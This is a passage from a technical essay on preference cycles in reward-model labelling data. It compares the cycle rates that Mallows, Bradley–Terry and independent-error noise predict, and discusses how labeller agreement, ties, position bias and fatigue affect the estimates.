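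The rate also stays the same in a list of any length, since a distant pair is as hard as a close one. Some authors instead report the coefficient of consistency ζ, which Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in their 1940 paper on paired comparisons. It equals 1 when there are no cyclic triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. Pokharel and colleagues show that for a large number of items, ζ is approximately 1 minus four times the cycle rate. Under independent errors that is $1-4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$, so labellers who are right two times in three have a ζ of only 0.11. If the cycle rate stays constant as items are added, ζ settles at a fixed value, but in Pokharel and colleagues' simulations of Bradley–Terry comparisons it rose steadily.

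The share of prompts with at least one cycle does grow with the number of responses. With four responses and $p = 2/3$, 57% of prompts contain at least one cycle, even though the cycle rate per triad is still 22.2%. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* cites a 1996 result that, with enough alternatives, even a small error rate will almost certainly connect all of them in one large cycle. Two papers can therefore report very different figures for the same noise if one measures cycles per prompt and the other measures cycles per triad.

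### Bradley–Terry noise and the direction of a loop

Developers who train reward models usually assume Bradley–Terry noise instead. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, labellers pick A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88.1% of the time. The probability that they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4%. The reverse cycle is equally likely, so the total cycle rate is 12.7%. Halving the gaps between the scores raises the rate to 20.8%, and doubling them lowers it to 2.8%. Crispino and colleagues also note that data generated from a Bradley–Terry model are often intransitive, especially when some scores are nearly equal.

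For a fair comparison with Mallows, suppose that labellers order neighbours correctly two times in three under every kind of noise. The only difference is then the probability $q$ that they get A–C right, and the cycle rate is

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{9}q = \tfrac{4}{9} - \tfrac{q}{3}.$$

| Kind of noise | A–C right | Cycle rate | Forward to backward loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 66.7% | 22.2% | 2 to 1 |
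| A fresh Mallows ranking for every comparison | 76.2% | 19.0% | 5 to 4 |
| Bradley–Terry, evenly spaced scores | 80.0% | 17.8% | 1 to 1 |

Labellers who are more accurate about the distant pair produce fewer cycles. The difference between cycle rates of 17.8% and 22.2% is fairly small, and a developer who misjudged the accuracy on neighbouring pairs by a few percentage points could easily miss it.

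The two noise models differ more in the direction of the loops. Under independent errors, a forward loop needs one error and a backward loop needs two, so the odds in favour of the forward loop are $p$ to $1-p$, or nine to one at 90% accuracy. If each comparison uses a fresh Mallows ranking, the odds are $2+\phi$ to $1+2\phi$, never more than two to one.

Bradley–Terry noise makes both directions equally likely, whatever the scores. To see why, write $v_A = e^{r_A}$ and likewise for B and C, so that A beats B with probability $v_A/(v_A+v_B)$. The probability of the forward loop is

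$$\frac{v_A}{v_A+v_B}\cdot\frac{v_B}{v_B+v_C}\cdot\frac{v_C}{v_C+v_A}.$$

In the backward loop the other response wins each comparison, so the numerators are $v_B$, $v_C$ and $v_A$. Their product and the denominators are the same as in the forward loop, so the two loops are equally likely under this formula, even though a backward loop requires two errors on close pairs and a forward loop requires one error on the distant pair.

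The converse also holds, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, a survey of derivations of the model. If the two directions are equally likely for every triad, and no preference is completely certain, the probabilities must have the Bradley–Terry form. One way to prove this is to pick a response C and define every other response's score as the logarithm of its odds of beating C. Equal loop probabilities imply that the odds of A beating B are the odds of A beating C divided by the odds of B beating C. The logarithm of the odds of A beating B is therefore the difference between their scores, which is the Bradley–Terry assumption.

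A reliable excess of loops in one direction would therefore count against Bradley–Terry even if the overall cycle rate looked normal. But a developer cannot call a loop forward or backward without knowing which response is really the best, and the three judgements that form the loop do not show that. The developer would need either a separate estimate of the central ranking or repeated judgements of the same triad.

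### Majority verdicts

Condorcet's example produced a majority cycle from three labellers with one ranking each, which requires a specific combination of rankings. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a loop. Each step needs at least two supporters to win its vote, which makes six in total, so all three labellers must agree with exactly two steps. For the forward loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rankings that do so are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each step gets two votes only if each labeller holds a different one of these rankings.

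The weights of these rankings are 1, φ² and φ², and their product is φ⁴. The backward loop needs A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C, whose weights multiply to φ⁵. In both cases there are six ways to assign the rankings to the labellers, so the rate is

$$\frac{6\phi^4 + 6\phi^5}{Z^3} = \frac{6\phi^4}{(1+\phi)^2(1+\phi+\phi^2)^3}.$$

If three people each rank the same three responses under Mallows noise, and the majority decides each pair, the result is a cycle 3.1% of the time at φ = 0.5. That is about a sixth of the rate when each pair is judged only once, by a different person. At φ = 1, where all rankings are equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of three rankings produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%.

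With five labellers, each step of the loop needs at least three votes, or nine in total. Five rankings can supply at most ten, so at most one labeller's ranking can agree with only one step. Counting the possible arrangements gives a total weight of $60\phi^6 + 180\phi^7 + 30\phi^8$ for the forward loop and $30\phi^7 + 180\phi^8 + 60\phi^9$ for the backward loop. The sum of these weights divided by $Z^5$ is the last formula in the table.

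Going from three labellers to five can raise or lower the rate of majority cycles. At φ = 0.5 the rate falls from 3.1% to 2.8%, but at φ = 0.7 it rises from 4.7% to 5.4%. The effect changes direction at about φ = 0.56, where a ranking puts neighbours in the right order 64% of the time. A developer with noisy labellers could therefore find slightly more majority cycles after moving from three judgements per pair to five, even if the labellers don't systematically disagree.

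For any φ below 1, the probability of a majority cycle among three items approaches zero as the number of labellers grows. Each labeller is more likely than not to order any given pair as the central ranking does, so by Condorcet's jury theorem the majority votes on all three pairs will almost certainly match that ranking, which contains no cycle.

Voting theorists usually express this in terms of a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote. With three options and no ties, a majority cycle occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With more options, a cycle can also occur among the options below a Condorcet winner. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) defines a majority cycle in a way that allows more than three options, but if there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cyclic triad.

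*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* notes that few people have studied this probability under the Mallows model, probably because the limit is trivial: the first option in the central ranking becomes the Condorcet winner with probability approaching 1. The paper therefore works out how fast this happens. For three options and a large odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the favourite fails to win is approximately

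$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\frac{\phi^{(n+1)/2}}{1-\phi}\left(\frac{2}{1+\phi}\right)^{n}.$$

With 101 voters and φ = 0.5, that is about 0.03%. Majority cycles must be rarer, because the favourite can also fail when another option wins outright. For large $n$, each additional pair of voters multiplies the probability by roughly $4\phi/(1+\phi)^2$. This factor is 8/9 at φ = 0.5 but 0.997 at φ = 0.9, so it would take an extremely large number of very noisy labellers for majority cycles to disappear.

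At φ = 1 they never disappear. All rankings are equally likely, so labellers are split evenly on every pair on average, and there is no correct verdict for the majority to approach. Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, give the long-known limit for three options. The probability of a Condorcet winner is

$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\arccos\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 91.2\%,$$

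which leaves 8.8% for majority cycles. The rate climbs towards this limit from 5.6% with three labellers and 6.9% with five. It stays well below the 25% of coin-tossing because each labeller's three answers have to fit a ranking, and this ties the three votes together.

The limit changes if we look only at close votes. Hazła and colleagues prove that when labellers rank at random and all three votes are almost tied, the probability of a cycle approaches 25%. A developer who selected the most contested prompts would therefore find a higher rate of majority cycles than in the full dataset, even if the labellers' rankings were pure noise.

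Comparing more options also makes a Condorcet winner less likely. Under random rankings with many voters, one exists 51.1% of the time with ten options and 25.5% of the time with 27. The majority-cycle rate per triad is still 8.8%, because a random ranking of ten responses also ranks any three of them at random. The formulas here apply only to odd numbers of labellers. With an even number, votes can be tied, so some of the cases without a Condorcet winner are ties and not cycles.

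These majority figures all assume that each labeller answers from one ranking. If labellers instead make errors independently on each pair, their majorities do too. At $p = 2/3$, a majority of three labellers is right on 74.1% of pairs, so 19.2% of triads (0.741 × 0.259) end in a majority cycle. With five labellers, 16.6% do. The rate for three labellers is about six times as high as with Mallows rankings, even though each labeller is equally accurate on neighbouring pairs. Using a different panel for each pair also raises the rate. If nine people each hold one Mallows ranking at φ = 0.5, and three vote on A–B, another three on B–C and the last three on A–C, 13.6% of triads end in a majority cycle.

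Suppose again that a developer finds 8% of triads cyclic, and that φ = 0.5 is the right noise level, which would have to be established separately. If a different person judged each of the three pairs, Mallows noise predicts 19.0%, far more than the developer found. If φ instead describes rankings of ten responses and the triads are drawn at random from those ten, the prediction is 7.5%, close to the observed 8%. If the 8% refers to majority votes of three people, each judging from a single ranking, it is more than twice the predicted 3.1%. If one person judged all three pairs from a single ranking, the prediction is zero, so even one cycle contradicts the model. Anyone who compares a dataset with "the Mallows rate" therefore has to say which of these rates they mean.

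## How should the noise level be set?

A developer has to set the noise level using evidence other than the cycles, because fitting it to the cycles is circular. Suppose 8% of triads are cyclic. Under the independent-error model, labellers who are right 91.2% of the time produce that rate, since 0.912 × 0.088 is 0.080. A developer who picks 91.2% for this reason will find that noise explains every cycle. The same would happen at any cycle rate up to 25%, because some accuracy between 50% and 100% would produce each of those rates.

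The circularity is sometimes harder to spot, as in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), for which five people compared pairs of texts that rebut a claim. For each person, the researchers ranked the texts by wins minus losses, and 83–89% of the person's choices fitted that ranking. This was a reasonable check that nobody was answering at random, but the remaining 11–17% could not serve as an error rate in a test for cycles, because the ranking came from the same choices. For a single triad, the best ranking fits all three choices if there is no cycle and two if there is one, so the share of choices that don't fit is always a third of the cycle rate.

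Estimating the noise level from the labels that a reward model contradicts has the same flaw. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that its model contradicted, which were 25% of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from 2022. A model that gives each response one score must contradict at least one label in every cycle, so this percentage also depends on the cycles.

### From agreement to a cycle rate

A better starting point is the agreement rate A, the probability that two judgements of the same pair coincide. In the independent-error model, two judgements coincide if both are right or both are wrong:

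$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p).$$

The expected cycle rate in this model is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{expected cycle rate} = \frac{1-A}{2}.$$

With this shortcut, the developer doesn't need to work out $p$ or know which response is really better. An agreement rate of 73% gives a cycle rate of 13.5%, and 65.7% gives 17.2%. The labellers' accuracy is higher than their agreement rate, at 84% and 78% respectively, because two labellers disagree whenever exactly one of them makes an error.

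The shortcut still works when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose labellers are right 95% of the time on half the prompts and 60% of the time on the other half, whichever pair they judge. They agree with each other on 90.5% of the easy comparisons and 52% of the hard ones, or 71.25% overall, so the shortcut gives a cycle rate of 14.4%. The true cycle rates are 4.75% and 24%, which also average 14.4% because the formula is linear in the agreement rate A. Averaging the accuracies first would give 77.5%, which implies too high a cycle rate, 17.4%.

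The average must weight each prompt by its number of triads. A prompt with three responses has three pairs and one triad, but a prompt with nine has 36 pairs and 84 triads. A plain average over pairs would give too little weight to prompts with many responses.

Labellers can differ in accuracy too. Suppose half of them are right 95% of the time and half 60%, on every prompt. A labeller who judges a pair twice gives the same answer 71.25% of the time on average, and 14.4% of within-labeller triads are cyclic. Two labellers drawn at random agree 65.1% of the time, and 17.4% of between-labeller triads are cyclic. If everyone shares one ranking, the shortcut is therefore right for both kinds of triad, as long as the developer uses repeat agreement for within-labeller triads and agreement between labellers for between-labeller triads.

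### Unequal pairs within a triad

The shortcut can fail when the three pairs in a triad are not equally hard. With Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1, two judgements agree 60.7% of the time on each close pair and 79.0% of the time on the distant pair. The average agreement is 66.8%, from which the shortcut gives a cycle rate of 16.6%, but the true rate is 12.7%.

The shortcut can also underestimate the cycle rate. Suppose a labeller can separate the extremes but not neighbours, so they always pick A over C and toss a coin for A–B and B–C. A quarter of the time, the coins favour B over A and C over B, which forms a cycle with A over C, so the cycle rate is 25%. The agreement rates are 50%, 50% and 100%, from which the shortcut gives only 16.7%.

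To see which way the error goes, let $e$ be the labellers' accuracy on each close pair minus one half, and $d$ their accuracy on the distant pair minus one half. Then

$$\text{true cycle rate} - \frac{1-A}{2} = \frac{(d-e)(d-5e)}{3}.$$

The shortcut gives the exact cycle rate if $d = e$, overestimates it if $d$ is between $e$ and $5e$, and underestimates it if $d$ is larger than $5e$. It overestimates the rate both for evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores and for a fresh Mallows ranking drawn for every comparison, because in both cases $d$ is larger than $e$ but at most $2e$.

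The choice of noise model matters more here than it did when the models shared the same accuracy on neighbours. This table gives them the same average agreement rate instead:

| Agreement rate | Independent errors | A fresh Mallows ranking for every comparison | Bradley–Terry, evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 13.5% | 9.4% (φ ≈ 0.26) | 8.7% |
| 65.7% | 17.2% | 14.0% (φ ≈ 0.36) | 13.5% |

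A computer can find φ by trying values until the average agreement over the three pairs matches the target. At 73% agreement, a dataset with 11% cyclic triads has fewer cycles than independent errors would produce and more than the other two kinds of noise would.

### Whose agreement?

The agreement rate between different people reflects both error and real disagreement. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C and the other 16% rank them C, B, A. Two labellers drawn at random agree on any pair 73.1% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is 0.731, and the shortcut gives 13.4%. If a different person judges each pair in a triad, each answer follows the majority's ranking with probability 84%, so the actual cycle rate is 0.84 × 0.16, which is also 13.4%. The developer would conclude that random error explains every cycle, although the dataset contains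 no errors and the cycles all come from the disagreement that the test was meant to detect. If the labellers judged the same pairs again, they would all repeat their answers, and this 100% agreement would give the correct baseline of zero.

Trained labellers who share a rubric may still disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts with a shared, calibrated rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches, which emphasised safety, engagement with the patient or cultural context. These were ratings, so they do not convert into A, but a developer who treated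 such differences as carelessness would set the noise level far too high.

The amount of disagreement also depends on which responses people compare. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of the responses to express contrasting values, and preferences varied widely within every country. The ordinary outputs of 21 language models covered a much narrower range. Labellers who compare such outputs may therefore have less to disagree about, and an agreement rate from one dataset may not suit another.

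Most published agreement rates compare different people's judgements. The older ones include InstructGPT's 73% and two that later papers quote. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives the rate at which researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's labellers, and *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure from AlpacaEval, a 2023 chatbot benchmark.

Several newer datasets used experts or detailed rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. The experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) checked agreement on 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers, and *TaP* (2025) checked it on 300 pairs of chatbot responses.

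| Judgements compared | Agreement rate | Cycle rate from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022, quoted by Wu | 63% | 18.5% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 73% | 13.5% |
| AlpacaEval, 2023, quoted by Yu and colleagues | 65.7% | 17.2% |
| *TaP* | almost 80% | about 10% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71.4% | 14.3% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | about 80% | about 10% |

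If the independent-error model holds, the cycle rates in the last column are upper estimates of what random error contributes, because some of the disagreement used to calculate them may reflect genuine differences in preference. The rates also depend on how the researchers defined agreement. If 65.7% were the rate at which each person agreed with the majority of three others, two individuals would agree only 61.3% of the time, and the expected cycle rate would be 19.3%.

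Filtering can make an agreement rate useless for setting the noise level. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This filtering may well improve training data, but it hides the noise. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three of them always match, so keeping the three that agree best would show perfect agreement. The effect is weaker in *HelpSteer3-Preference* because labellers chose among six grades.

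### Asking the same person twice

Repeat agreement can isolate error because a labeller with stable tastes makes the same choice again, however unusual those tastes are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a figure for AI responses. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. At that level of agreement, the shortcut gives a cycle rate of 16%.

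People were more consistent when they had a clear favourite. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The corresponding cycle rates are 13.1% and 20.7%.

With 75 comparisons, the 68% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the expected cycle rate could be anywhere from 11% to 21%. The researchers also counted a tie at the second sitting as a change. If one repeat in ten was a tie, and half of those would have matched the first answer had people been forced to choose, agreement would have been 73% and the expected cycle rate 13.5%.

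The 68% repeat agreement is lower than several of the agreement rates between different people. Apart from sampling error, this could not happen if the same people judged the same pairs. For any pair, let $r$ be the probability that a given labeller picks A over B. Repeat agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of $r$ across labellers, which cannot be negative. The published figures come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much people disagree. A developer needs both kinds of agreement from the same pairs.

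For between-labeller triads, the developer can turn each labeller's repeat agreement into an accuracy,

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2},$$

and average the accuracies before calculating $p(1-p)$. This allows for careless labellers without counting differences in taste as error.

The main weakness of this approach is that people may remember their first answer and repeat it without judging the pair again. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty per cent succeeded, and the researchers estimated that 17% did so because of memory. A task designed to interfere with memory made no difference.

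If a share $m$ of repeat answers comes from memory and the rest are fresh answers that agree at rate $A$, the observed agreement is $m + (1-m)A$. If memory supplied 17% of the repeats in a study with 68% agreement, the fresh answers would agree 61% of the time, and the expected cycle rate would rise from 16% to 19%. Memory may have less effect after three days. Schwarz and colleagues describe one experiment with health questionnaires in which reliability was about the same after two days as after two weeks. Waiting longer reduces the role of memory but gives people more time to change their minds.

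Asking labellers to confirm their choices would make labels look far more reliable than they are, so it can't replace asking the question again. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people compared chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time.

### Answers without an opinion

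In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents answered the same political question almost at random on different occasions. Researchers call such answers, given by people who have no opinion on the question, non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some RLHF annotations are non-attitudes. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

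An unbiased non-attitude acts like a coin toss, which the shortcut can handle. If labellers have no opinion on a fifth of the prompts and are right 90% of the time on the rest, the expected cycle rate is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 9%, or 12.2%.

Inconsistent answers can also be biased. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters in the PluriHarms dataset gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, although this figure alone doesn't prove a bias, because some close verdicts would flip no matter which raters were removed. A noise level measured after such filtering will be too low for the unfiltered data.

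The developer has to include repeated questions because it is hard to predict who will be inconsistent. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the variation. Repeated questions will not detect a labeller who consistently reads the instructions differently from others. This is an advantage when setting a noise level, because such a difference is systematic and does not belong in the baseline.

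The same researchers report that in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, one person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms the figure was 36%, but many of those prompts were only similar, and some differed in meaning. Neither percentage can be used as A, because a large change in a score need not reverse a choice between two responses.

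### Ties, position and fatigue

When labellers see no difference between two responses, the interface determines whether they can record a tie. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with an eight-point scale, which forces a choice. A forced choice between two equally good responses is close to a coin toss and can easily complete a preference cycle.

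Ties also make agreement rates hard to interpret. When two people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44% of the time but avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time. Putting 44% into the shortcut gives a cycle rate of 28%, higher than coin-tossing would produce, while 90% gives 5%. The shortcut assumes only two possible answers, so neither rate is the right input.

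Dropping ties leaves only two possible answers but removes many of the hardest comparisons. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), people comparing images agreed 83.8% of the time when neither chose a tie, which implies that 8.1% of triads are cyclic. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties in chatbot comparisons are concentrated where the two models are closely matched. The 8.1% therefore applies only to pairs where people chose a preference, and a developer who uses such a figure should count only triads without ties. This rule still excludes more comparisons from some labellers than from others. In an aesthetic comparison task described in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators never chose a tie and others chose one up to 25.7% of the time.

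Position can also affect choices. In a psychology experiment that Wu cites, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In the aesthetic comparisons, annotators chose the option labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, although some of that range may reflect which images they saw.

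The left-right layout of repeated questions affects the estimated cycle rate. Suppose that one time in five a labeller picks the left-hand response without reading, and is otherwise right 85% of the time. If the sides are random, their overall accuracy is 78% and their cycle rate is 17.2%. Repeating each pair in the same layout would give an estimate of 16.2%, and reversing every pair would give 18.2%. Reversing a random half gives the correct figure. These errors are small, but they can be much larger for other labellers. A labeller who always clicks left would agree with themselves perfectly in an unchanged layout, giving an estimated cycle rate of zero, even though 25% of their triads would be cyclic.

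Developers can show annotators some pairs again in the opposite order during an ordinary labelling task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design for similarity ratings of two responses, and every repeated rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Similarity ratings are weak evidence of how stable preferences are, but the same design would work for choices.

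Fatigue makes errors cluster in time. *RLTHF* names heavy workloads as a source of wrong labels in public datasets. Suppose labellers are right 90% of the time when fresh and 60% when tired, and spend half their working time in each state. If they judge all three pairs of a triad in the same state, 16.5% of their triads will be cyclic. If they are always fresh when they answer the repeated questions, agreement will be 70%, and the shortcut will give an estimate of only 15%. Labellers should therefore answer the repeated questions on the same kind of working day as the originals.

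Labellers may also remember their earlier choices within a triad. Someone who recalls picking A over B and B over C may choose A over C just to be consistent. This lowers the within-labeller cycle rate without making the first two judgements more accurate, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that labellers are careful. Putting the three comparisons in different sittings makes this less likely, but fatigue can then differ from one pair to the next, which raises the expected cycle rate in the example to 18.8%. The shortcut gives the same 18.8% if the repeats fall at random in fresh and tired hours.

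## How often do cycles occur in real preference data?

To use any of these baselines, a developer needs an observed cycle rate to compare it with. No one seems to have published a count of cyclic triads in human comparisons of chatbot text. The closest human figures come from listeners who compared electronic sounds and designers who compared AI-generated graphics. Most published rates for text come from AI models that judge responses in place of people.

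### Why so few datasets can show a cycle

Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, too few for a triad. HH-RLHF has two responses for each conversation. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, visitors enter a prompt and vote on two anonymous responses. Comparisons from different prompts cannot form a cycle, so such a dataset can contain millions of comparisons and almost no triads.

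Datasets with more responses per prompt often contain rankings or scores, which rule out cycles within one person's answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked the responses to each prompt, and labellers for ImageReward, a dataset for training image generators, ranked four to nine images per prompt. UltraFeedback, a popular text dataset, contains scores for each response on four criteria. The scores on any one criterion can't form a cycle, because a response with a 5 beats one with a 4, and both beat one with a 3.

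Some datasets derive preferences from scores less obviously. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of these preferences cannot form cyclic triads, even though there are more than four comparisons per question. Two of the dataset's three sources hold only about 53,000 comparisons in total, so at least 95% of the preferences must come from the third, SHP-2, a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 treats one post as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has the higher vote score. A cycle of these preferences would therefore require a post to have a higher score than itself.

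An interface can also prevent cycles. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) suggests software that skips any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. A labeller who has picked A over B and B over C never sees A against C, because the software fills in A. This saves a lot of work when there are many items to compare. The resulting data has a within-labeller cycle rate of zero, even if the labeller is careless.

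*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a dataset without these obstacles. Six chatbots answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The six answers to each question form 15 pairs and 20 triads, so the whole test has 1,200 pairs and 1,600 triads. If the votes were spread evenly, they would cover every pair at least once. Ties would remove some triads, and most of the rest would mix different people's judgements, but anyone with the votes could count the cycles in a few hours.

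Without such a count, claims that human preferences are often cyclic rest on other evidence. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns as often present in human feedback and cites a 1969 psychology paper and a 2024 paper on a training method. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a very large collection of preference pairs, describes human preferences as often intransitive and explains how its pipeline corrects or down-weights choices that create cycles. Its evidence for the improvement is an agreement rate.

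Researchers have had to construct their own cyclic data to test new kinds of reward model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) searched UltraFeedback for sets of three responses where A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another and C beats A on some criterion, then labelled each pair by the criterion that produced the cycle. The resulting four datasets, of 216 to 363 examples each, can show whether a model can learn a cycle but not how often a labeller would produce one, because no labeller switched criteria in this way. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

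### Listeners who contradict themselves

The sound experiment, in which 37 of 46 listeners contradicted themselves, is the clearest human example of within-labeller cycles. The published paper, *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2019), gives the full design. A computer turned a motion-capture recording of a cellist's bowing into an abstract sound, and the researchers made 11 variants by slowing it down or removing changes in pitch, volume or direction.

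Listeners had to pick the sound that better evoked human movement even when they found it difficult, and they could not return to earlier answers. Nobody told them that the movement came from a cellist.

Crispino and colleagues attribute the contradictions to reporting errors, which occur with probability θ in their model. They suggest that people discover their own ranking gradually as they hear more pairs, and find it harder to remember their earlier answers as they go. They also tried a version in which listeners confuse two sounds more often if the two are close together in the listener's own ranking.

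To see whether 37 out of 46 is a lot, we need to know how many triads each listener completed. Twelve sounds form 66 pairs and 220 triads, and each listener judged 30 pairs chosen at random. The probability that these include all three pairs of a given triad is

$$\frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{66 \times 65 \times 64} \approx 8.9\%,$$

so a listener completed about 19.5 triads on average. With θ = 0.1, the error rate in most of the researchers' simulations, about 1.8 of them would be cyclic.

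If cyclic triads occurred independently of each other, about 17% of the 46 listeners, or eight, would have none. The experiment found nine consistent listeners. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation is rough. One wrong answer typically affects about two complete triads, so cyclic triads tend to cluster, which leaves more listeners with none. But a listener with no cyclic triads can still be inconsistent, because of a longer loop through four or more sounds. Even so, the result fits an error rate of around 10% much better than one of 5%, which by the same method would leave 18 consistent listeners.

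The experiment could provide a much more informative number, the share of cyclic triads among the about 900 that its 46 listeners completed in total. Pokharel and colleagues show that if the pairs are a random selection, this share is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads. It would give the cycle rate to within a few percentage points.

The listeners also disagreed with each other systematically. A model that split them into three groups of similar size, each with its own central ranking, fitted the data well. One group ranked the sound with the full range of pitch, volume and movement first, and another ranked it last. The group that ranked it last put a sound with full movement but no changes in pitch or volume first, while the other two groups put that sound second to last. These differences cannot explain the 37 inconsistent listeners, but they would add cycles to a dataset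 that took each of the three choices in a triad from a different listener.

### Majority cycles among designers

The best figures for majority cycles come from graphic design. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared posters, flyers, logos and similar work from four image generators. Five designers judged aesthetics: overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other five judged how well the designs followed a written description: overall preference, colour, spatial layout and typography. Each of the nine criteria had its own set of 80 prompts.

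For every prompt, each designer saw all six pairs of the four designs and clicked on the left or right design in each pair. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each designer's six choices and used the resulting ranking in their analysis.

The released data contain no cycles within any designer's answers. Each ranking covers four triads, so nine criteria, 80 prompts and five designers give 14,400 triads. If designers slipped independently on just 1% of comparisons, about 143 of these would be cyclic. It is hard to believe that people clicking through pairs were perfectly consistent on this scale. The absence of cycles probably comes from how the study collected or processed the choices, especially since the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled. It should not count as evidence that professionals never contradict themselves.

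For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the majority votes of the five designers formed a cycle among any three of the four designs. Over all nine criteria, 84 of 720 prompts (11.7%) had at least one cycle. The share ranged from 6.2% for typography in the description group to 15.0% for three other criteria.

Zhu and colleagues compared these rates with a null model in which every designer ranks the four designs at random, which produces a majority cycle on 21.1% of prompts. This agrees with the 6.9% rate per triad for five random rankings. Four designs contain four triads, so there are 0.28 cyclic triads per prompt on average, but some prompts have two, so fewer than 28% have at least one. All nine observed rates were below 21.1%, and four of the differences were statistically significant. They conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking and do not form factions, although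 a low cycle rate may not be enough to exclude them.

Three older datasets were put into the same form by repeatedly drawing four items and five people. In a survey of about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, 10.7% of these draws had a majority cycle. The rate was 14.6% for MovieLens film ratings and 6.0% for AI-generated images from HPSv2. The HPSv2 figure covers only the four best image generators, because the large quality gap between good and bad ones would have made agreement too easy.

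### A null model with some agreement in it

Random rankings are a weak null model, because any agreement between designers reduces the number of majority cycles. To test whether random error explains the cycles, a developer needs a null model in which designers agree as much as the real ones did. Such a model can be built because Zhu and colleagues report how similar the designers' rankings were.

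Their measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. For overall aesthetic preference, the mean τ between two designers was 0.159, so they agreed on about 58% of pairs.

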